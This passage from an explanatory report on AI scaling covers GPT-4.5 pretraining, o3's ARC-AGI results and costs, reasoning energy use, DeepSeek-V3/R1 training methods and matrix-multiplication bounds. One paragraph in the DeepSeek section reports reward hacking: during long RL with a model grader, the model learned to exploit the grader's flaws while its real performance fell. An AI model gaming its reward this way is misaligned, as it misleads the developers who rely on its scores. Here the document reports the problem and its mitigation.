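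Counting bytes is a crude way to compare the two. Most of what a child sees in one second is nearly identical to what it saw the second before, and children born blind learn to reason well. LeCun's argument is more convincing for physical skills such as clearing a table than for mathematics or law, where most of what people know is already written down.

In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Sara Hooker, who used to lead the research lab at the AI company Cohere, challenges the link between size and ability. The main evidence is that small models now often beat much larger ones. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) lists two of the examples: Meta's Llama-3 8B beats Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Hooker found the same trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard of open models.

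This is good evidence that parameter counts are a poor guide to ability, but the models differ less in computation than in size. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B had 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND rule, the smaller model took about a fifth of the training compute, though it has only about a twentieth of the parameters. Better data and methods presumably made up the remaining difference. They would help a large model too, so Hooker's examples show that computation is not the only thing that matters, but they don't show that more of it no longer helps. Hooker's other objection, that scaling laws predict loss but not abilities, is harder to answer, because it means a company can't know in advance what abilities a run like GPT-4.5's will produce.

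Hooker also sat on the 12-member panel behind the third report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), published in November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, summarises the panel's reasons: new high-quality data is scarce, and the computation for leading models costs too much. The panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time spent reasoning to drive the next phase. The headline overstates the panel's finding. In the conclusions reproduced by Smith (2026) in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years and describes a shift towards computation at answer time, which is still computation. It also warns readers to expect as many surprises in the next five years as in the last five, if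 the pace continues. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) acknowledges that the previous panel, in 2021, underestimated how far scaling would go.

Many researchers shared these doubts at the time of GPT-4.5. In a survey of nearly 500 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (cited in AI Now Institute, *AI Now 2025 Landscape Report*, 2025).

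Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so a curve of rising scores must flatten near the top, and this can be mistaken for a limit on scaling. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) fits an S-shaped curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exams. On this curve, 90% takes about 10^25 FLOP and 95% takes 5.6 times as much, which Shukla regards as a small gain for the extra computation. But going from 90% to 95% also halves the number of wrong answers, so the gain is not obviously small.

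### Pretraining after GPT-4.5

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its final training run took less computation than GPT-4.5's. Transformer points out that another hundredfold step would have required about 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development was still on course to rise, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI attributes the smaller training run to OpenAI moving computation to where it produced larger gains, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training computation than GPT-4.5.

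When Gemini 3 appeared in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini project, credited better pretraining and better training afterwards, and wrote that the improvement over Gemini 2.5 was as large as any the team had seen. He didn't say how much of it came from more computation and how much from better methods, and Google didn't publish the figures needed to tell. AI as Normal Technology's essay *Is AI progress slowing down?*, written before GPT-4.5's release, called it premature to declare model scaling dead. It also advised readers not to trust industry leaders' forecasts, since those leaders had changed their minds so abruptly. That advice applies to Vinyals and Chen as much as to Sutskever, who has his own research company to promote.

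Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that models improved rapidly during 2025 in language, reasoning, coding and mathematics. But those models combined pretraining with a great deal of reinforcement learning, so their gains support the weak claim about scale rather than the strong one.

GPT-4.5 bears mostly on the strong claim, and is modest evidence against it. About ten times the computation, with much the same kind of training, improved the model's reasoning but left it far behind a smaller model trained directly on reasoning. This doesn't refute the claim, because the result of one tenfold increase shows little about what several would do. *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that the largest training systems went from about 7 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 2022 to 10^20 in 2024 and 10^21 in 2026. A pretraining run with ten times the computation of GPT-4.5's would therefore now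 take no more time than GPT-4.5's did.

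## OpenAI's o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles: paying for reasoning at answer time

OpenAI used more computation to pretrain GPT-4.5, whereas with o3, a reasoning model, it used more to answer each question. In December 2024, a preview version of o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles on which GPT-4o had scored 5%. At later prices, that result cost more than $4,000 per puzzle.

### A new rule in every puzzle

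François Chollet designed ARC-AGI in 2019. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), the grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and a puzzle typically gives two to six example pairs.

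A very small puzzle of this type could look like this, with numbers for colours and dots for empty cells:

| Row | Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after | Test, before | Test, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | · 2 · | · · · | 5 · · | · · · | · 6 · | · · · |
| Middle | · · · | · · · | · · 4 | · · 4 | · · · | · 6 · |
| Bottom | 3 · · | 3 2 · | · · 4 | 5 · 4 | · 7 · | · 7 · |

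The first example fits at least two rules: coloured cells might fall to the bottom, or the bottom row might show which colour each column contains. The second example rules out the latter, because one 4 stays on top of the other. Cells must therefore fall until they reach the bottom or another cell, so the 6 lands on the 7.

Chollet wanted a test that a model couldn't pass by remembering similar problems. In his view, ordinary language models store millions of small programs learned from human text, fetch the one that fits the question and run it. With enough training data, a model can score well on almost any familiar task this way. Each ARC-AGI puzzle has a different rule and requires only basic ideas, such as what counts as an object, so training on a wide range of text helps little.

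Language models' scores on the puzzles rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Simple programs that tried large numbers of possible rules had reached up to 50% years earlier, so the puzzles were hard for language models in particular.

### The test of December 2024

ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, reports the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). It tested o3 at two settings, which differed in how many times the model attempted each puzzle.

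| | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score on 100 unpublished puzzles | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score on 400 public puzzles | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Tokens per unpublished puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Minutes per unpublished puzzle | 1.3 | 13.8 |

ARC Prize reported that the higher setting used roughly 172 times as much computation as the lower one. Dividing the tokens by the attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt at both settings, so practically all of the extra computation went into more attempts rather than longer ones.

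OpenAI has not published o3's size. If o3 had 50 billion active parameters, the 2-FLOP rule would give about 3 × 10^16 FLOP per puzzle at the low setting and 6 × 10^18 at the high setting. All 100 puzzles at the high setting would then have taken about 1/500 of the computation used to train GPT-3.

The dollar figures have changed twice because the preview model had no price of its own. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the original figure of $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles at the low setting, which works out to $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro, which was ten times as high, and Data Phoenix reported the new estimate as around $200 per puzzle. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens.

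| Estimate | Low setting, per puzzle | High setting, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $17 to $20 | Not disclosed (about $3,400 at the same rate) |
| March 2025 | About $200 | About $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $26 | $4,560 |

The number of tokens stayed the same throughout. The dollar figures are estimates of what a customer would have paid, and are a poor guide to what OpenAI spent on electricity and chips. ARC Prize paid people about $5 per puzzle.

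Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and credited o3's architecture, writing, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." But if o3 and GPT-4o shared a pretrained model, as SemiAnalysis reported, the difference came from reinforcement learning and the computation o3 used to answer. That fits the weak claim about scale, provided the same training also helps in other fields.

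However, OpenAI had trained the preview model on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize never tested a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, with less computation available per question and no direct training on the puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort. These scores are still about ten times GPT-4o's, so training on the puzzles can't account for the whole gain.

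### How more computation improves the answer

Besides writing a longer chain of thought, a model can use extra computation to attempt the problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, six attempts include a correct answer about 6% of the time, and 1,024 attempts almost always do. Someone or something must then identify the correct answer. In mathematics or programming, a checker can often do this. Another method is to take the most common answer. If 30% of attempts give the right answer and 20% agree on a particular wrong one, a vote among six could easily go wrong, but a vote among 1,024 will almost certainly be right. If those percentages are reversed, extra attempts make the vote more likely to choose the wrong answer.

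Chollet did not know how o3 worked, but he suspected that it searched through possible chains of thought, using a second model to pick out the promising ones. He pointed out that a model evaluating chains written in ordinary language may be wrong on unfamiliar problems, whereas a computer program that expresses the rule can be run on the examples to see if it reproduces them.

Accuracy often rises in proportion to the logarithm of computation, so each tenfold increase in computation adds about the same number of points. A simple explanation is that puzzles vary enormously in difficulty. The model may need about ten attempts to solve some puzzles, a hundred to solve others, and a thousand to solve the hardest. If a test contains equal numbers of each kind, every tenfold increase in attempts adds the same number of solved puzzles. The pattern must eventually end, because no score can exceed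 100% and the model may be unable to solve some puzzles at all.

Using 172 times the computation raised o3's score on the unpublished puzzles by 11.8 points, or about 5 points per tenfold increase. This roughly halved the share of wrong answers, from 24.3% to 12.5%. Two settings are too few to show the shape of the curve relating score to computation.

Longer chains of thought don't necessarily produce better answers. When ARC Prize tested the released o3, the answers that came back first were more often right, and o3 tended to use more tokens on the answers it got wrong. This is partly because harder puzzles take longer. But on puzzles that o3 solved at both medium and high effort, it consistently used more tokens at high effort to reach the same answer.

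### Why later tokens cost more

Standard attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so a text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons, and a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many.

Writing 57 million tokens as a single chain would take about a thousand times as many comparisons as writing them as 1,024 separate chains, which is one reason to make many short attempts. But a separate chain can't use results from the others.

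Companies can also change how attention works. Epoch AI measured how long four models took to produce their first token as the input grew, with reasoning switched off. The delay grew with the square of the input length for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, and almost in proportion to the length for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, according to the September 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI inferred that the two companies had made very different architectural choices, and that comparing every token with every other contributes much less to Claude's delay. The test covers only reading a long input, and it measures delay rather than cost, which can differ because a company can use more chips to shorten the delay.

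Memory also makes long outputs more expensive. The stored keys and values of a long chain take up room on the chip, so fewer users' chains fit at once and each fetch of the parameters serves fewer people. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, found that each token near the end of long outputs took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as one in the first 8,000 or so. By then, the number of chains running together had fallen to between 19% and 37% of its initial level, while the chips still drew 78% to 94% of their initial power.

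### The energy cost of switching reasoning on

Yang and Armour also measured what reasoning adds by testing the same models with and without a chain of thought on the same hardware, which gave 44 pairs. The seven tests covered instruction following, general knowledge, science, two kinds of mathematics, programming and tool use.

Turning reasoning on raised the average score by a median of 4.5 points and multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average. Eight of the 44 pairs scored lower with reasoning, all of them from Alibaba's Qwen family, whose median change was −0.7 points. Nvidia's Nemotron models gained a median of 20.6 points, and the GLM models gained a median of 12.0. Models that already scored well without reasoning gained less.

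The limits on output length affect these results. The limit was between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens per answer, depending on the test, and an answer cut off before its conclusion counted as wrong. Reasoning raised the share of answers that hit the limit from 3% to 17%, and the share was between 25% and 62% for the four Qwen configurations with the largest losses. The median gain of 4.5 points therefore reflects a fixed limit on length, and it combines mathematics with tasks where reasoning helps less.

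Yang and Armour then ran four models with limits of up to 128,000 tokens. Going beyond 32,000 tokens raised scores on the 2026 AIME mathematics contest by 7 to 25 points and used 1.1 to 6.1 times as much energy. For the final doubling of the limit, the energy used per additional point was 1 watt-hour for one Nemotron model and 239 watt-hours for a GLM model.

The choice of model can matter more than whether it uses reasoning. On one workstation chip, IBM's Granite model with reasoning scored 77.6, while Google's Gemma model without reasoning scored 79.5 and used about one twenty-seventh of the energy. A model with reasoning had the highest score on each of the three main hardware platforms, but on each one a model without reasoning came within five points of it and used between a sixth and a quarter of the energy.

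### Does the gain stop at the training limit?

Some models stop improving once they use as much computation on a task as they did in training, while others keep improving well past that amount. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, calls the continued improvement "compute extrapolation". For example, if the longest chain of thought during reinforcement learning was 100,000 tokens, a model with compute extrapolation would keep improving beyond that length, while a model without it would do no better with a million tokens than with 100,000.

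A single very long training task shouldn't decide where the limit lies, so Tillman sets it at an amount N such that 99% of the training compute went on tasks that used at most N FLOP each. Two numbers then describe a model:

- **Ceiling.** This is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. A model that improves up to 20N has a ceiling of 20.
- **Slope.** This compares the gain beyond N with the gain that the curve below N predicts. If the curve predicts 10 more points and the model gains 5, the slope is 0.5.

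Tillman judges that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 stopped improving when given more computation per task than they had used in training, and that labs began to overcome this only in the last year, perhaps only in some fields. Public evidence is limited because companies rarely publish how much computation each task used in training. Apple's puzzle tests are consistent with his view of R1, which wrote fewer tokens on the hardest puzzles even though it had plenty of its token budget left. Yang and Armour's models did improve with longer outputs, but nobody can tell whether they were extrapolating without knowing their training limits. o3's 1,024 attempts don't resolve the question either, since sampling many answers and choosing among them can improve results even if the model hasn't learned to use more computation.

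If every model stopped at its training limit, harder problems would need more expensive training as well as more expensive answers. Compute extrapolation lets a company train on tasks of moderate length and pay for very large attempts only on the few problems that justify the expense. Tillman expects the highest ceilings in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can easily check its progress. He lists the number of agents working together as another quantity that a model could learn to scale.

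### ARC-AGI after o3

The original puzzles no longer separate the leading models. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on them, at a cost per task that Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called negligible. Cognizant trained a specialised model with only 75 million parameters from scratch on ARC puzzles, and it solved about 76% of the public set. Training and answering together took a little over four hours on one H100 chip, or at most about 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP. Because the model learned only from ARC data, its score is not evidence of general reasoning. It solved about 17% of the harder second version of the test.

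That version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in March 2025 with the same format and more complicated rules. GPT-4.5 and o3-mini scored 0%, and the released o3 scored below 3%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% by July 2026.

ARC Prize also runs a contest for systems that work offline under a tight limit on computation. In 2025 the best entry scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize. On 4 December 2026 ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed the 85% needed for the grand prize (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% with open-source AI and no internet access, according to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists the contest's budget as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about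 42 cents each. In 2024 o3's low setting cost about 60 times as much per puzzle, and those puzzles were easier.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games without instructions. The model has to discover the controls, rules and goal by playing. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. Each level's score is the number of moves a good human player needed divided by the number the model needed, with the result squared and capped at 1. A model that takes twice as many moves as the human gets 25%. Every leading model scored below 1% at first.

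| 2026 | Model | Standard test | Keeping its reasoning between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

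The last column matters because the standard test discards the model's private reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes it chose to write. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI raised the same model's score almost fivefold by keeping the reasoning and summarising older material. The model's lower score on the standard test was therefore partly due to lost memory rather than weak reasoning.

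Practice may explain some of the rise. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and The Decoder notes that Opus 5's gains were much narrower on Witness, a private set of similar games. When a Witness game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that when Astra kept its reasoning, it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize considers this meaningful progress towards generalisation but not proof of general intelligence, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals. It plans a fourth version for early 2027 to test whether models can invent new ideas.

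### Ord on recurring costs

Toby Ord, who called the returns to pretraining poor but predictable, argues that gains from reasoning have a further drawback because a company pays for a long chain of thought every time the model answers, whereas it pays for training once and can spread that cost over all the answers. A training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, within the range estimated for GPT-4.5, takes as much computation as 200 billion answers of 10,000 tokens from a model with 50 billion active parameters. A billion people would reach that total with 200 questions each. If progress depends on ever longer chains, a model might be able to do a job but cost more than a person, as o3 did on ARC-AGI.

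Ord also estimated that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from 100 times more at answer time. If so, progress through training would be even more expensive than progress through longer answers. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarises Epoch AI's objection that the estimate rests mainly on OpenAI's charts for o1. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, so the charts are poor evidence for an exact ratio.

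Epoch AI's main reply is that the cost of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, as chips improve and models learn to reach the same answer in fewer tokens. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in cost disappears in two to three years. Costs on ARC-AGI-1 fell even faster. The high setting's $4,560 per puzzle would have fallen to between $120 and $360 by July 2026, when GPT-5.6 beat the score for a negligible amount. Developers can also turn a recurring cost into a one-off cost by having a model write long chains of reasoning, keeping those that lead to correct answers and training the next model on them.

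Ord's argument is stronger for the hardest current problems. When one task becomes cheap, users move on to longer, harder ones, so their total spending can rise even as the price of any given task falls. In a May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI expected demand to exceed supply if current trends continued, which would raise the price of the best models. It also expected smaller, cheaper models to match them soon afterwards.

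More reasoning can also lower the total cost. On the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% for $49,791 with reasoning switched off, and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. This is probably because a model that first works out the rules of a game wastes fewer moves, and every move requires another call to the model.

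## DeepSeek-V3 and R1: strong reasoning from less computation

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the language model V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, in January 2025. V3 scored close to GPT-4o on many tests, and R1 matched OpenAI's o1 at competition mathematics. Both needed far less training computation than GPT-4.5. DeepSeek also published the models' parameters and much of its method, so outsiders can work out how much computation the reasoning took.

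### The training run

V3 has 671 billion parameters, but each token uses only 37 billion of them. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about ten times GPT-3's training compute, a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, and between 1/30 and 1/150 of the estimates for GPT-4.5. If every token had used all 671 billion parameters, the run would have taken about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

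According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Each chip therefore did about 340 trillion useful FLOP per second, 14 times the rate of GPT-3's chips. This is about a third of an H800's top speed with 16-bit numbers, and a sixth of its top speed with the 8-bit numbers that V3 mostly used.

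### Experts, 8-bit numbers and compressed attention

Most of the reduction in computation comes from the mixture of experts. In most of V3's layers, the feed-forward step contains 256 small experts, each with its own stored vector. The model multiplies a token's vector by each of these to score the experts, sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs in proportion to the scores. According to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), each token uses about 1/18 of the model's parameters. This is more than 8/256 because every token also uses the attention parameters and some other shared parameters.

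Without correction, training tends to send most tokens to a few experts. DeepSeek added a number to each expert's score. The training program lowered this number when the expert received too many tokens and raised it when the expert received too few. The number affects which experts a token goes to, but not how much weight their outputs get.

Using experts reduces arithmetic but not memory, because the chips must still hold all 671 billion parameters. Tokens must also travel between chips to reach their experts. In V3's training, this communication would have taken about as long as the arithmetic, so the engineers ran the two at the same time.

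V3 also did most of its multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in theory is twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so the program must scale each group of numbers to fit the available range. One unusually large number can push the small ones in its group down to zero. DeepSeek limited this error by scaling small groups separately, using groups of 128 numbers for the tokens' vectors and blocks of 128 by 128 for the parameters.

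Adding up the products caused another problem, because the H800's matrix units keep only about 14 bits of a running total. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's program therefore moved the partial sum to a more precise 32-bit register after every 128 products. It also kept attention, the choice of experts and a few other sensitive steps at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

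Compressed attention mainly saves memory when the model answers. A standard transformer stores separate keys and values for every attention head. In each layer, V3 stores one short vector per token, plus a small part that records position. It multiplies the short vector by further matrices to reconstruct the keys and values. This saves memory, so more users' texts fit on a chip at once, which helps a reasoning model that writes long answers.

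### What the published cost covers

DeepSeek calculated V3's training cost of $5.576 million by multiplying the number of chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It later published the same calculation for R1 and for R1-Zero, an earlier experimental model.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
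| V3: later training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The V3 figure leaves out salaries, earlier research, and the test runs used to choose the architecture, methods and data. V3's later training used reasoning written by a model from the R1 series, and the 5,000 chip-hours counted for that stage are far too few to include training that model. R1's figure leaves out preliminary experiments on a model with 30 billion parameters.

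The $5.6 million for V3's final training run should therefore be compared with the cost of other final training runs, not with the billions that OpenAI spends on computation for research each year. By that comparison, V3 was still cheap. The R1 work added only about 5% to V3's chip-hours.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they trained R1-Zero from the pretrained V3 by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked examples. Each round of training had three steps:

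1. The model wrote 16 answers to a question in mathematics, programming, science or logic.
2. A program compared each final answer with the known solution, or ran the code on test cases. Correct answers earned a reward, and so did putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.
3. The training program compared each answer's reward with the average for the group. It made the tokens of the better answers more likely and those of the worse answers less likely.

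The size of the adjustment depends on the answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

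DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. The model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when it gave the most common of 16 answers. (Early summaries such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) give 71.0% instead of 77.9%.) On the hardest problems in MATH, another collection of contest questions, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

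The answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward depended on length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and scores and lengths rose sharply. Some of the improvement therefore came from more computation per answer.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from the pretrained model and alternated reinforcement learning with training on examples. The largest batch had about 800,000 examples. The table compares the results with GPT-4.5's. DeepSeek and OpenAI each ran their own tests, so small differences mean little.

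| Test | V3 | R1 | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 36.7% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 71.4% |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 38.0% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 62.5% |

R1 recalled about half as many facts as GPT-4.5 but matched it in science and scored more than twice as high in mathematics. GPT-4.5's huge pretraining run seems to have added a lot of knowledge, while a small amount of reinforcement learning seems to have done more to improve reasoning. Memorised contest answers can't explain R1's mathematics result, since it also solved 75% of the 2025 AIME, which took place after its training.

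The method depends on a reliable checker. No program can check whether an essay is good, so for general tasks DeepSeek used another model as the grader. When this training ran too long, the grader's scores kept rising while performance on programming contests fell, because the model had learned to exploit the grader's flaws. DeepSeek therefore limited these rewards to the last 400 steps of R1's training. R1 also improved little at fixing real software faults, because each test took too long to run for large-scale reinforcement learning. These limits are a problem for the weak claim about scale, which requires a training method that turns computation into ability across many fields.

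### Did the training create the reasoning?

If reinforcement learning only brings out reasoning that pretraining has already produced, it is less surprising that training R1-Zero took so little computation, and pretraining accounts for more of the model's reasoning ability.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then solved more problems when given dozens or hundreds of attempts.

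To see how this can happen, suppose a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. With one attempt per problem, the model is more reliable after training, and its average score rises from 15.5% to 47.5%. But it can now solve a smaller range of problems. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model would almost certainly solve A and would have a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model would never solve B.

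Wen and colleagues replied in 2025 that many of the original models' successes were lucky. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right one through bad reasoning. When they required the reasoning to be correct too, the trained models stayed ahead. However, Yue's team had found the same pattern in programming, where a guess rarely passes the tests.

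Liu and colleagues at Nvidia answered differently, by training for longer. In *ProRL* (2025), they gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model more than 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a wide mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks that the original had failed in every attempt.

DeepSeek's own evidence mostly supports the view that pretraining matters. Guo and colleagues write that V3's pretraining text contained a large amount of step-by-step reasoning, including answers by OpenAI's models that people had posted on the web. This gave reinforcement learning plausible attempts to select from. They also tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which became repetitive as their answers lengthened and made no real progress on AIME. But it did work on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, which reached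 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. Alibaba released Qwen2-Math-7B before the first reasoning model existed, so copied traces from reasoning models can't explain that gain, though ordinary mathematical writing might.

The training procedure explains why both sides can find support. It can only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 answers will contain a success about 1.6% of the time, so short training will mostly make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. But as the model improves, it starts to solve some harder problems, and it can learn from those successes too. Long training on varied problems could therefore take a model well beyond its starting point.

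The distinction matters less than it seems for how much computation reasoning takes. Training that makes the first attempt reliable saves the computation needed to make many attempts and pick out the correct one.

### Can the multiplication itself be made cheaper?

DeepSeek reduced the number of multiplications and the resources each operation used, but it still multiplied matrices by the schoolbook method. The product of two n-by-n matrices has n² entries, and each entry takes n multiplications, so the method takes n³ multiplications in total.

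In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Take the earlier example, with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) in the first matrix and (5, 6) and (7, 8) in the second. Strassen's seven products are:

| Product | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | (1 + 4) × (5 + 8) | 65 |
| P2 | (3 + 4) × 5 | 35 |
| P3 | 1 × (6 − 8) | −2 |
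| P4 | 4 × (7 − 5) | 8 |
| P5 | (1 + 2) × 8 | 24 |
| P6 | (3 − 1) × (5 + 6) | 22 |
| P7 | (2 − 4) × (7 + 8) | −30 |

Additions and subtractions then give the four entries:

- top left: P1 + P4 − P5 + P7 = 19
- top right: P3 + P5 = 22
- bottom left: P2 + P4 = 43
- bottom right: P1 − P2 + P3 + P6 = 50

This takes 18 additions and subtractions instead of 4, which isn't worthwhile when the entries are single numbers. But the entries can also be large blocks of numbers, which take far more work to multiply than to add. As Quanta Magazine (2022) explains, the method can be used again inside each block, and the saving grows with every level. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* gives about 282 million multiplications, compared with 1.07 billion by the schoolbook method. For matrices with n rows and columns, the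 number of multiplications grows as n^2.807.

Researchers then spent decades lowering the exponent, and Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) lists the records. The table shows what some of the exponents would mean for n = 10,000, roughly the width of GPT-3's matrices, if only the exponent mattered.

| Method | Exponent | Operations | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
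| Schoolbook | 3 | 10^12 | None |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 1.7 × 10^11 | 6-fold |
| Coppersmith and Winograd, 1990 | 2.376 | 3.2 × 10^9 | 310-fold |
| Google DeepMind, August 2026 | 2.371177 | 3.1 × 10^9 | 330-fold |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 10^9 | 1,000-fold |

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published a 111-page proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication can go no lower than 9/4, which Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Many researchers had expected it to be 2. The Russian news report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) outlines the argument, which is that a lower exponent would let circuits that check lists for repeated items shrink to a size that earlier results had ruled out. OpenAI also published a version for methods without division in Lean, a language that lets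 a computer check every step. The written proof allows division as well, and shows that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least half of n^(9/4) multiplications or divisions, however many additions a method uses. For n = 10,000 that is 500 million, so no exact method could cut the standard method's 1 trillion multiplications by more than a factor of 2,000.

### Why developers don't use the fastest methods

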